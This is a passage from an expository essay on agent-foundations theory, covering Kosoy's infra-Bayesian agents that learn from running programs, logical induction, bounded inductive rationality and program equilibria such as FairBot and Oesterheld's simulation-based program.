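With a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit, H1 has a weight of about 2^−20, or one in a million. If each round provides one bit of evidence, the agent needs about 20 rounds to learn H1. P1 is too slow to run before the deadline, but the agent can record the inputs and the correct bits, then run P1 on the inputs overnight to see whether its outputs match the correct bits.

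Even after learning H1, the agent can't use it to make predictions, because P1 takes a thousand times longer than the deadline allows. It also can't prepare the answers in advance unless it knows which inputs will come up, so it has to guess and earns an average of 0.5 per round.

H2 would let the agent predict every bit in time, but learning it directly takes about 500 rounds. If each round provides only a hundredth of a bit of evidence, the agent needs about 2,000 rounds to learn H1 and 50,000 to learn H2.

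A prior that favours fast programs makes little difference. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one, the speed prior, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists among the ways of limiting AIXI's computation. If each doubling of the running time lowers a program's weight as much as one additional bit of length, then running 10,000 times faster than P1 makes up for only about 13 of P2's 480 extra bits. Kosoy suggests a similar rate for measuring the complexity of policies, because searching through n bits by brute force then counts about as much as storing them.

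A TRL agent can use its free time to learn M instead. It runs P1 and P2 on the same inputs and compares their outputs, which requires no new observations of the world. If H1 and M are both true, the bit equals the output of P1, which equals the output of P2, so the agent can run P2 and answer in time.

| What the agent has learned | Evidence from the world | Steps per prediction | Average reward per round |
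|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | About 20 bits | 1,000,000, too slow | 0.5 |
| H2 | About 500 bits | 100 | 1 |
| H1 and M | About 20 bits | 100 | 1 |

Hypothesis M takes about 520 bits to describe because its description includes both programs. The agent still gains because the evidence for those 520 bits comes from the envelope, where observations may be much easier to obtain than in the world.

### What the tests can establish

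Suppose the agent already has a candidate for P2. If the candidate disagrees with P1 on at least 1 per cent of inputs, it passes 690 random tests with probability at most 0.99^690, or about one in 1,000. The tests take about 690 million steps, which is less than a second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

If the agent has no candidate, it has to choose among about 2^501 programs of up to 500 bits. After about 35,300 random tests, the chance that any program with an error rate of 1 per cent or more has passed them all is below one in 1,000. The agent needs to run P1 only once for each input, which takes about 35 billion steps in total, or 35 seconds on the same machine.

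The agent therefore has enough data, but no computer could try 2^501 programs on it. Kosoy's example assumes that the agent has plenty of computation in its free time and can use it to learn M, but does not explain how the agent finds P2. An efficient method would need to use some structure in the programs, such as a way to build P2 from smaller pieces that the agent can test separately.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent either. They could disagree on an input the agent hasn't tried, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. The agent can test every 20-bit input in about 10^12 steps, which takes less than 20 minutes, but testing every 60-bit input would take more than 30 million years.

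The agent can do well without a proof. If the environment draws its inputs the same way the agent drew its tests, and P2 is wrong on at most 1 per cent of them, the agent earns at least 0.99 per round on average. If the environment draws them differently, it may keep showing the agent the few inputs on which P2 is wrong. To guard against this, the agent can run P1 overnight on a sample of the day's inputs and stop relying on M if it finds a mismatch.

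The agent must also choose its tests at random. In her later note on learning, Kosoy explains that if the agent selects them by a fixed rule, Murphy can make the computations behave differently on the tested inputs than on the others. For instance, Murphy could choose a table in which P1 and P2 agree on every input the agent will test and disagree everywhere else.

### Two kinds of samples

Kosoy suggested that the example could be made into a rigorous requirement for TRL agents. Suppose M is a purely mathematical hypothesis, H is any hypothesis about the physical world, and both are true. The agent should learn to exploit them together if it gets enough "mathematical" samples relative to the complexity of M and enough "physical" samples relative to the complexity of H. Here, a hypothesis is more complex if its prior probability is lower.

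An agent exploits a hypothesis when it gets the reward that the hypothesis makes possible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly counts an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent that has learned H1 and M in this sense answers with P2, whether or not it can state that the two programs are equivalent.

Kosoy left the requirement in words. One way to write it, again as a reconstruction, is

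(maximin value of H and M) − (average reward over T rounds) ≤ f(K(H), T) + g(K(M), N).

T is the number of rounds in the world, N is the number of computations the agent has run, and K is the number of bits in a hypothesis's prior weight, so K(H1) is 20. The term f should shrink to zero as T grows, and g as N grows.

If a learner could not separate the two kinds of samples, its bound would instead have a single term, f(K(H) + K(M), T). In the example, it would have to learn 540 bits from the world rather than 20. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a result by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy that regret in a bandit problem grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned. If f grew in the same way, the loss from learning about the world would be about five times larger with 540 bits than with 20.

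A proof would first need a precise distinction between mathematics and physics. In the reconstruction, a hypothesis is purely mathematical if it restricts only the table y. M does this, but H1 and H2 do not, because they connect entries in the table to what the agent observes.

The function f can't depend on complexity alone. The random 20-bit password in the previous section is no more complex than H1, but it takes far longer to find. A theorem would have to exclude such environments or include another measure of how hard they are to explore. It would also have to deal with traps.

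On the mathematical side, the computation needed for a sample depends on the program. If P1 took a century to run, the agent couldn't test M overnight, even if M had a short description. In the later note, Kosoy therefore proposes that the bound should reflect both a hypothesis's description length and the computing resources needed for its most informative tests. She does not require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt.

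That note divides the agent into three parts. A Simulator runs computations on request. A Learner chooses which computations to request and, at the end of training, writes a program. A Controller then runs this program to interact with the world in real time. Kosoy's formal condition on the Learner requires its average excess loss to shrink to zero as training continues.

The condition covers learning about mathematics but not about the physical world. Kosoy argues that traps make it impossible in general to learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, so this agent relies on a fixed prior for physics. The agent must learn both H and M to meet the 2019 requirement, so a proof that some Learner satisfies the later condition would establish only part of that requirement.

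### The envelope as part of the world

So far, the only downside of running a program has been the time it takes. But a real envelope is a physical machine, and a program running on it could overwrite files, attack other computers or damage the agent itself. The computer that the agent uses to think may therefore contain traps of its own.

In the later note, Kosoy has the Learner ignore such side effects, because considering them usually conflicts with the unlimited experiments that learning requires. Suppose an agent believes that each new program has an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying it. If it tries 100,000 programs, it accepts a risk of almost 10 per cent. An agent that judges each policy by its worst case, and whose hypotheses allow any program to be fatal, would never run any program.

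Kosoy hopes to choose a prior between these extremes. Under such a prior, the vast majority of programs would be harmless, so the agent would be neither too afraid to run them nor overconfident about their safety. Conventional security measures would make a suitable prior easier to find, because they would make fewer programs dangerous. Whether this works depends on facts about the actual machine, which can't be derived from a regret bound that assumes computations are harmless.

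An agent might also change its envelope. In a note on agents that plan for events after their own death, Kosoy treats most modifications of an agent as destroying it and replacing it with another. She makes an exception for modifications that the model of the agent represents explicitly, such as a TRL agent reprogramming its own envelope.

A TRL policy determines which programs the agent runs on the envelope as well as how it acts in the world. Two agents can therefore behave identically in the world and still have different policies, for instance if one computes the answer before pulling a lever and the other makes a lucky guess. Kosoy compares the agent's exchanges with the envelope to conscious thoughts, and she adds that the envelope's power is itself a measure of an agent's intelligence.

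According to Kosoy, a TRL agent's reward could also be defined by the result of a program, such as the number of objects of some kind in a simulated world. The agent might never see the whole simulation, but it could run parts of it on the envelope. It would also look for copies of itself inside the computation, because their actions would affect the result.

### Other models of agents with limited computation

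Kosoy notes that TRL is related to neural Turing machines, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka introduced in 2014. A neural Turing machine is a neural network with an external memory. By learning through gradient descent how to read from the memory and write to it, the network can learn simple procedures such as copying or sorting a sequence. A TRL agent's computer already executes any program exactly, so the agent instead has to learn which programs are worth running and what their results mean for its decisions.

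Hutter's AIXI*tl* limits computation more rigidly. It first searches for programs it can prove never overestimate the reward they will earn. In each round, it runs all of these programs for up to *t* steps and follows the one that has the highest reward estimate. In the example with the two programs, a limit of 1,000 steps excludes any policy that runs P1 before answering. A policy that runs P2 needs a program of at least 500 bits, and to include it, AIXI*tl* would have to allow time for up to 2^500 programs in every round. It gives every program the same limit, even irrelevant ones, and cannot use idle time overnight to work on M.

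Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, is a standard for judging programs. Given a machine and a distribution over environments, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected utility. Every step of computation counts, including the steps spent deciding what to compute. For the machine and environment in the example, a bounded-optimal program could contain P2 from the start, because the definition doesn't require the program to discover anything. The TRL requirement applies to an agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in, and it must hold whichever hypothesis is true, not only on average. The two ideas are compatible, and one could ask which program for choosing envelope commands is bounded-optimal.

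Russell had earlier worked with Eric Wefald on rational metareasoning, which treats computations as actions and chooses them by their expected benefit. Suppose an agent can take option A, which is worth 5, or option B, which it estimates is worth 4. A computation would reveal the exact value of B, which is 8 with probability 0.2 and 3 otherwise, but running it would reduce the agent's payoff by 0.3. With probability 0.2, the agent would switch to B and gain 3, so the computation has an expected benefit of 0.6. The net benefit is 0.3, so the agent should run the computation.

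A TRL agent faces a similar choice in every cycle, but the calculation requires a probability for the result of a computation that the agent hasn't run. If the agent's hypothesis doesn't determine the result, Murphy chooses a table in which B is worth 3. The agent would then lose 0.3 by running the computation and gain nothing, so it doesn't run it.

The agent would run the computation if it had learned a further regularity, for example that in a long series of such decisions, at least one computation in five reveals an option worth 8. Its guaranteed average would then be 5.3 per decision with the computation and 5 without it. The agent could learn this regularity by running some of these computations and recording the results. However, "at least one in five" is an inequality, so the fast learning rates for equations may not apply.

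## Learning mathematical facts from computation, with and without logic

A TRL agent assumes the worst about any output that its hypotheses leave open. People usually do better. For example, a mathematician may be fairly confident of an unproved conjecture. Two other theories describe how a limited agent could form such beliefs. Logical induction assigns a probability to every mathematical statement, while bounded inductive rationality estimates the reward from the agent's next choice.

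### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has shares that each pay $1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 must buy and sell that sentence's shares at 50 cents.

Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner publishes its prices, and traders respond to them. A trader is a program that takes the day number n and produces, in time polynomial in n, a strategy for buying and selling at the market's prices.

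Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it spent on the first nine days. From then on, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day, without limit.

In this case, the trader exploits the market. In the general definition, a trader's holdings have a value each day under each assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

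A slow program may output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but the run may last far beyond day n. If shares in these claims stayed cheap, a trader could keep buying them, wait for the proofs and collect the profit. The criterion rules this out, so the day-n price of the claim about input n must approach $1 as n grows, however long the runs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the next ones. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the day-n price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

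Programs that never stop are a harder case, and a TRL agent sees only timeouts from them. If no proof exists that such a program runs forever, a logical inductor can't become certain that it does. But it learns to give a probability near zero to the program stopping within any computable time limit.

Constructing a logical inductor requires finding prices that traders cannot exploit, even though the traders' orders depend on those prices. A sentence can refer to its own price, for example "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". This sentence is true and worth buying at 40 cents, but false and worth selling at 60 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which the trader did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at 40 cents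 and sells at 60 does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once.

Their algorithm takes a list of traders that grows every day, holds each trader to a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then sets the day's prices so that the large trader can't exploit them. For sentences about their own price, the prices settle so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

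The algorithm is computable but impractical. Trying every combination of whole-cent prices for just 20 sentences would take about 10^40 checks. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to reason about, and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast they take effect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, adds that the theory gives neither an upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do nor a usable estimate of the computation it needs for a task.

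The criterion also does not constrain prices on any particular day. A trader can gain only a finite amount in a million days, so a market could have absurd prices for that long and still be a logical inductor. The criterion would therefore guarantee nothing about the one decision made by the program with ten seconds to decide whether to cooperate.

### Bounded inductive rationality

An agent could use a logical inductor's probabilities to calculate the expected reward of each action. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that this fails because the agent also has to judge what would happen if it took an action it isn't going to take. Choosing at random some of the time would solve the problem, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. Their theory starts from choices and rewards instead of probabilities.

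In each round, the agent picks one of a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent, with a recommended option and a promised reward for each round. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions.

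- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds has an upper limit of at most zero as T grows.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. If it does so infinitely often, it must also keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over these tests, must fall towards minus infinity across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

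Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with bets on pi, and the example here adds specific numbers to theirs. In every round, the agent can take a sure payment or bet on a new digit far into pi's binary expansion. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sure payment is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance.

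One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average, which it could do by always taking the sure payment.

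Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It gains an average of 0.01 per test, so its record rises in the long run, and the agent has to stop rejecting this hypothesis too. The agent's estimates must now average at least (0.49 + 0.6)/2 = 0.545. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5, which raises the required average to 0.55. The agent can earn that much only by betting on the digit in almost all odd rounds and taking the sure payment in almost all even rounds.

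A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit loses an average of 0.4 per test. The agent may reject it in most rounds but must keep testing it occasionally, forever.

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or less if it can't afford that much. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, which lets it bid again. In the paper's example, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

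The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. But hypothesis number 1,000 would need more than 10^200,000 rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.5 from its allowance alone. An allowance that shrinks with √n instead of n shortens the wait to about 60 billion rounds, but raises the bound on overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.003 per round. A designer therefore has to trade off the accuracy of the agent's estimates against how soon unlikely hypotheses can bid.

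The agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it considers. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time of order g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, no BRIA for the class of all such hypotheses can run in time of order g(t). As with logical induction, the guarantees apply only in the long run.

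### Regret and games between such agents

Oesterheld and colleagues use an adversarial offer to illustrate why the theory doesn't use regret. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice in advance and want to make the other one. A BRIA learns to take A almost every time and earns 0.5 per round.

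However, this agent has a regret of 0.5 per round against the best fixed option in hindsight, because B would have given a reward of 1 each time. An agent that took A in only half the rounds would have a regret of 0.25 but would also earn only 0.25. Kosoy's benchmark avoids this result because the hypothesis that A gives a reward of 0.5 has a maximin value of 0.5, so an agent that always takes A has no regret against it.

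Oesterheld and colleagues also study two BRIAs that play the same game in every round. They prove that, for any distribution over pairs of actions that gives each player more than it could guarantee with a single fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will settle on a pattern of play as close to that distribution as one likes. Conversely, a BRIA whose class of hypotheses includes the simplest ones earns at least that guaranteed amount in the long run.

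In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player can secure a reward of 1 by defecting. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate and get 3 each. In ordinary repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later retaliation, but each BRIA aims only at its reward in the current round.

The timing of their tests can explain how the agents keep cooperating. Suppose both usually cooperate, and each considers a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 5. If they test it in the same rounds, both defect and get 1, so each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 4 and they can keep cooperating. If they test it in different rounds, the agent that defects gets the promised 5 and can't keep rejecting the hypothesis.

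The theorem shows that cooperative pairs exist, but two BRIAs designed by different people might never coordinate their tests. A pair that defects 99 per cent of the time also satisfies the conditions.

### Beliefs about programs in TRL

A TRL agent's hypotheses can leave a program's output open until the agent runs the program, so the agent doesn't need a price for every statement or a promise for every decision.

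| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief about a program it has not run** | A probability for each statement about the output | An estimate of the reward from acting on a guess | A set of possible outputs |
| **What changes the belief** | New theorems and the traders' orders | Rewards in test rounds | Outputs of programs it runs |
| **Standard of success** | No efficient trader gains without limit at bounded risk | Average reward matches the promises of reliable hypotheses | Low regret against the maximin value of true hypotheses |
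| **Main result** | A computable algorithm exists | A computable algorithm exists | Conjectured regret bound |

Kosoy credits logical induction with helping to move her from strict Bayesianism towards incomplete hypotheses. In the half-predictable sequence from the section on incomplete hypotheses, a trader in logical induction can bet on the even bits and ignore the odd ones, just as an incomplete hypothesis can describe only the even bits. But Kosoy doesn't think logic is the important part of logical induction.

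### Does an agent need logic?

Demski and Kosoy argued about this in the 2019 discussion that led to TRL, and again later in comments. Demski starts from the idea that an agent's ultimate goal is reward, but that it can learn a lot by predicting what it will see. Prediction is a different task from acting and provides far more feedback. For example, a person can learn much about crossing a road by watching the traffic before stepping out.

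He argues that reasoning about computations can help in the same way. An agent can invent problems, run programs to check its answers, and keep the methods that work. He then assumes that these methods carry over to programs that take too much computation to run. He concludes that this reasoning should appear in a theory of rational agents, because any sufficiently advanced agent probably does something like it.

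Kosoy disputes the analogy with prediction. Her regret bounds refer only to reward, but she proves them using algorithms that build models and make predictions, so the proofs show what prediction contributes. She knows of no comparable result for logic and wants the advantage of using logic stated precisely.

Kosoy and Demski disagree less about programs that take a lot of computation to run. Kosoy expected that an agent that proves theorems about programs it can't run would be either infeasible or no better than a simpler agent without logic. Demski replied that he meant an agent that practices ways of reasoning on programs it can run and so learns to judge harder ones. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit. In her example of the slow program and the fast one, a TRL agent learns from test runs that one can replace the other, without formal logic.

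Demski also suggested that agents who learn by thinking have "lots of tries" before their first real try. Kosoy answered that if learning theory proves some performance impossible, no agent can achieve it, regardless of how it works internally. She added that an agent must first learn the rules of chess from some sequence of experiences, and Demski accepted this point.

Kosoy and Demski still disagree about what a theory should explain. Kosoy thinks researchers can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to say what such agents achieve. Demski also wants to understand the reasoning itself. He values logical induction, whether or not it improves a regret bound, because it explains how someone can have sensible beliefs about a conjecture before there is a proof.

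In the later exchange, Kosoy asked for a simple scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent fails because it doesn't respect logic. Demski used "respecting logic" to mean roughly that an agent is certain of every logical truth it could prove within some limit. He conceded that he probably couldn't construct such a scenario, and he expected reinforcement learners to cope even with Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent that reasons about its own proofs. But he complained that their success would not reveal the correct reasoning.

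This concession leaves little support for the claim that agents need built-in logic to earn reward. Logical induction doesn't fully provide the explanation Demski wants either. A shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), calls the mechanism for updating beliefs "not very transparent".

Still, logic can have the kind of advantage Kosoy asks for. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another computes n(n + 1)/2. An opponent picks n, and the agent has time to run only the formula. Random tests can show that the formula is rarely wrong, but they can't rule out exceptions, and the opponent might pick one. A proof by induction takes a few lines and covers every n, so it guarantees a reward that the tests can't.

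Even so, the designer does not need to build logic into the theory of the agent. A TRL agent could run a proof checker on the envelope like any other program. If the agent has learned that the checker accepts only true claims, one accepted proof that the two programs agree lets it rule out every possibility in which they differ. Kosoy is fairly sure that a TRL agent can represent any such reasoner as a program whose answers it trusts. She also expects that using only such opaque programs would require too much data and computation, and suggests combining them with hypotheses whose structure the agent can use.

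### Beliefs that change without an observation

Radical probabilism, a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, holds that a rational person's probabilities can change without their learning any particular fact. Demski gives the example of someone who sleeps on a question and wakes up with a firmer opinion but can't name any new evidence. These changes must still follow rules. For example, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each now seems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors satisfy a version of this rule in the limit.

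Suppose an agent has collected today's weather measurements and has a program that uses them to simulate tomorrow's weather. The program takes all night to run. In the evening, the agent thinks the program is equally likely to output "rain" or "dry". It believes that rain has a probability of 0.9 if the output is "rain" and 0.1 if it is "dry". Its probability of rain is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

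In the morning the output is "rain", and the agent's probability of rain rises to 0.9. The output followed from information the agent already had in the evening, and the agent hasn't looked at the sky or taken another measurement since.

If the agent has no probability for the output, the chance of rain in the evening could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.1 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on dry weather. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by flipping a coin to choose between the two bets. If it knows that the program will finish by morning, it can wait and use the output to choose its bet, which guarantees 0.9. The difference of 0.4 gives a TRL agent a reason to run the program.

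Kosoy argues that TRL incorporates radical probabilism, which allows an agent to change its beliefs without an observation. Such an agent behaves as if it had updated on "secret evidence", and a TRL agent gets this evidence from its computer. For example, if the agent changes its beliefs about the weather after running a program, someone who could see only those beliefs would see no reason for the change. The agent's complete history also includes the program's output, which is what it updated on.

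Demski agreed that one can describe the change this way but objected that TRL still relies on a fixed update rule. He prefers a theory that doesn't have to identify the side channel through which the evidence arrives. Logical induction allows many ways of changing one's mind but excludes those that a trader could exploit, whatever happens inside the reasoner.

Kosoy doubted that exploitation by traders is the right test. If an agent's environment contains no such traders, it isn't clear why their possible profits should matter to an agent that wants reward. Demski called this a weakness of the approach, but defended it by pointing out that the same kind of betting argument leads to many properties that seem desirable for other reasons. He said he would welcome a formal connection to practical success.

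He would also model people as radical probabilists, because they change what they want by thinking about it, often in ways they endorse. Kosoy finds it fairly easy to imagine having a fixed utility function, apart from inconsistency in how she weighs the present against the future.

A harder case for TRL is an agent that wants only to press a button at some point, and can always put it off until tomorrow. If the agent never presses the button, finite computation may not reveal this. A logical inductor can still assign a probability to the claim that the agent will eventually press it, and Demski sketched an argument that an agent using these probabilities would press the button. Kosoy was sceptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future and asked for a rigorous theorem. Demski had not worked out how a TRL agent would handle the problem.

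Demski suspected that a broader theory could include both infra-Bayesianism and radical probabilism, but he did not know what formalism would unify them. In logical induction, each share has a single price. A market could instead have separate prices for buying and selling, such as 10 and 90 cents for a share in tomorrow's rain. The gap would represent the same ignorance as a set of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and a night of computation could narrow it.

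## Reasoning about another agent as a form of observation

If another agent is a program, a TRL agent can run it on the envelope just as it runs a weather simulation. The output is an observation about how the other program will act, and the agent can get it before the game starts.

The output is useful only with a hypothesis that connects it to the world, for example that the other player's move is whatever program Q outputs on this input. Under that hypothesis, Murphy can't make the player's move differ from Q's output. The agent needs the right code and the right input. If the other player is a learner, the agent also needs the contents of that player's memory, because a learner's move depends on what it has learned so far. If Q makes random choices, one run gives only a sample of its behaviour.

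During the game, the agent can replace Q with a program that takes less computation if it has learned that the two give the same answers, as in the earlier example of the slow program and the fast one.

### Running, watching and proving

Suppose Q plays one game a day, receives the day number as part of its input, and cooperates except on every fiftieth day. An agent that has watched Q on days 1 to 49 has seen it cooperate every time and has no reason to expect anything else. An agent that runs Q on the input for day 50 learns that Q will defect that day. An agent that proves from the source code that Q defects exactly on multiples of 50 knows Q's move for every day.

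Watching another agent requires no access to its code, but it only shows what the agent did in past situations. Running the code shows what the agent does on one input, even one that has never come up before. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. It can also be quicker than running the code; for example, if the code counts to a trillion before giving an answer, a proof can establish the answer without the counting.

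Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe simulation and proof as closely related in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, because a completed run is itself a proof of what the program does on that input. In practice, one may be available without the other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a large neural network is easy to run, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

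### A population of learners

In the 2019 discussion, Demski observed that when agents know a lot about each other, for instance from source code, a single game starts to resemble a repeated one. He wanted a standard of rationality that would capture this. Kosoy replied that she would study a population of learning agents in which successive pairs play one-shot games, each agent seeing the other's source code before the game. The agents could then learn from experience how to reason about code. She thought that a model in which agents try to prove theorems about each other was poorly motivated by comparison.

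In this setting, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so it has no record of its current partner's past moves. But after 1,000 games it could have learned that the code it saw always matched how its partners played, or that programs with a certain structure finish within a second. The games provide what Kosoy calls physical samples, and running code between games provides mathematical samples. Her proposal is a few sentences long and doesn't include a theorem about what such a population would learn.

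Kosoy assumes that agents see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider agents that see less, such as an agent that can query a model but can't see its weights. In their framework, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent may have submitted. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information about the opponent led to more cooperation, both in the equilibria that existed and in those that simulated evolution selected.

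### Two programs that run each other

The simplest way to use the other player's code is to run it and copy its answer. This works well against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if both players submit a copying program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

A time limit alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each program has ten seconds, gives half its time to the program it runs, and defects if that run times out. The innermost run always times out, so the run that started it defects, and every run above that one copies the defection. Two programs that were meant to cooperate with each other therefore both defect.

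If a copying program instead cooperates after a timeout, other programs can exploit it. An opponent could wait six seconds and then defect. The copying program runs it for only five seconds, gets a timeout and cooperates, so the opponent gets a payoff of 5.

### Checking for an exact copy

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. This program avoids the regress because it compares the two texts without running either.

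If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this idea to papers by Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These payoffs can be unfair. For example, one player may cooperate 60 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which gives them 3.8 and 1.8 respectively. The second player accepts this because it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

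The main weakness is that the programs must match exactly. Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that cooperation breaks if one program has an extra space, or if it is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect".

The copy-checking program is also hard to learn about by testing. If an agent runs it against a million random programs, the copy-checking program will almost certainly defect every time, just like a program that always defects. The agent might conclude that the two are equivalent, although the copy-checking program cooperates with a copy of itself. An agent that tests how a program behaves towards others may therefore learn little about how the program would behave towards the agent itself.

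### Looking for a proof of cooperation

A more flexible program, often called FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs of this kind. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to face the same regress as two copying programs, since each needs a proof about a program that is also searching for a proof.

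The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any statement P, if PA proves "if PA can prove P, then P is true", then PA proves P. We expect everything PA proves to be true, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies the theorem by letting P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

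1. If PA can prove P, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so P is true.
2. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so it can be carried out within PA. PA therefore proves "if PA can prove P, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. It cooperates only when it has a PA proof that the other program cooperates. As long as what PA proves about the programs is true, no such proof can exist for a program that defects, so no program can exploit FairBot.

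The argument works just as well for defection. Oesterheld explained to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If two programs each look for a proof that the other defects, and defect if they find one and cooperate otherwise, they both defect. A designer therefore has to make the programs look for a proof of the good outcome.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later described a variant that is easier to understand. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against an exact copy, the two halves of this statement are equivalent, so the proof is immediate and doesn't require Löb's theorem.

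FairBot as described may search forever, so an agent with a deadline cannot use it. In 2019, Critch studied a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, and argued that two copies still cooperate if this length is large enough. Levine lists finding the required length as an open problem, and adds that solving it for a particular proof system would require checking a technical condition of Critch's theorem and using a repaired version of the argument for cooperation.

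Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results about such programs in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. When an outcome depends on an unanswered question about the length of a proof, their theorem states the dependence but leaves the question open. There is still no general way to work out whether ten seconds would be enough.

### Simulating with a small chance of cooperating

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that avoids the regress without a proof. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its output. When two such programs play each other, each nested run has a probability ε of ending the chain. The last run cooperates and every run above it copies that output, so both players cooperate.

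A chain has 1/ε runs on average, counting the outermost one. A smaller ε therefore takes more computation, but it also makes the program cooperate less often with defectors. The figures below use the payoffs from the first section.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Payoff to a program that always defects | Payoff to Oesterheld's program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
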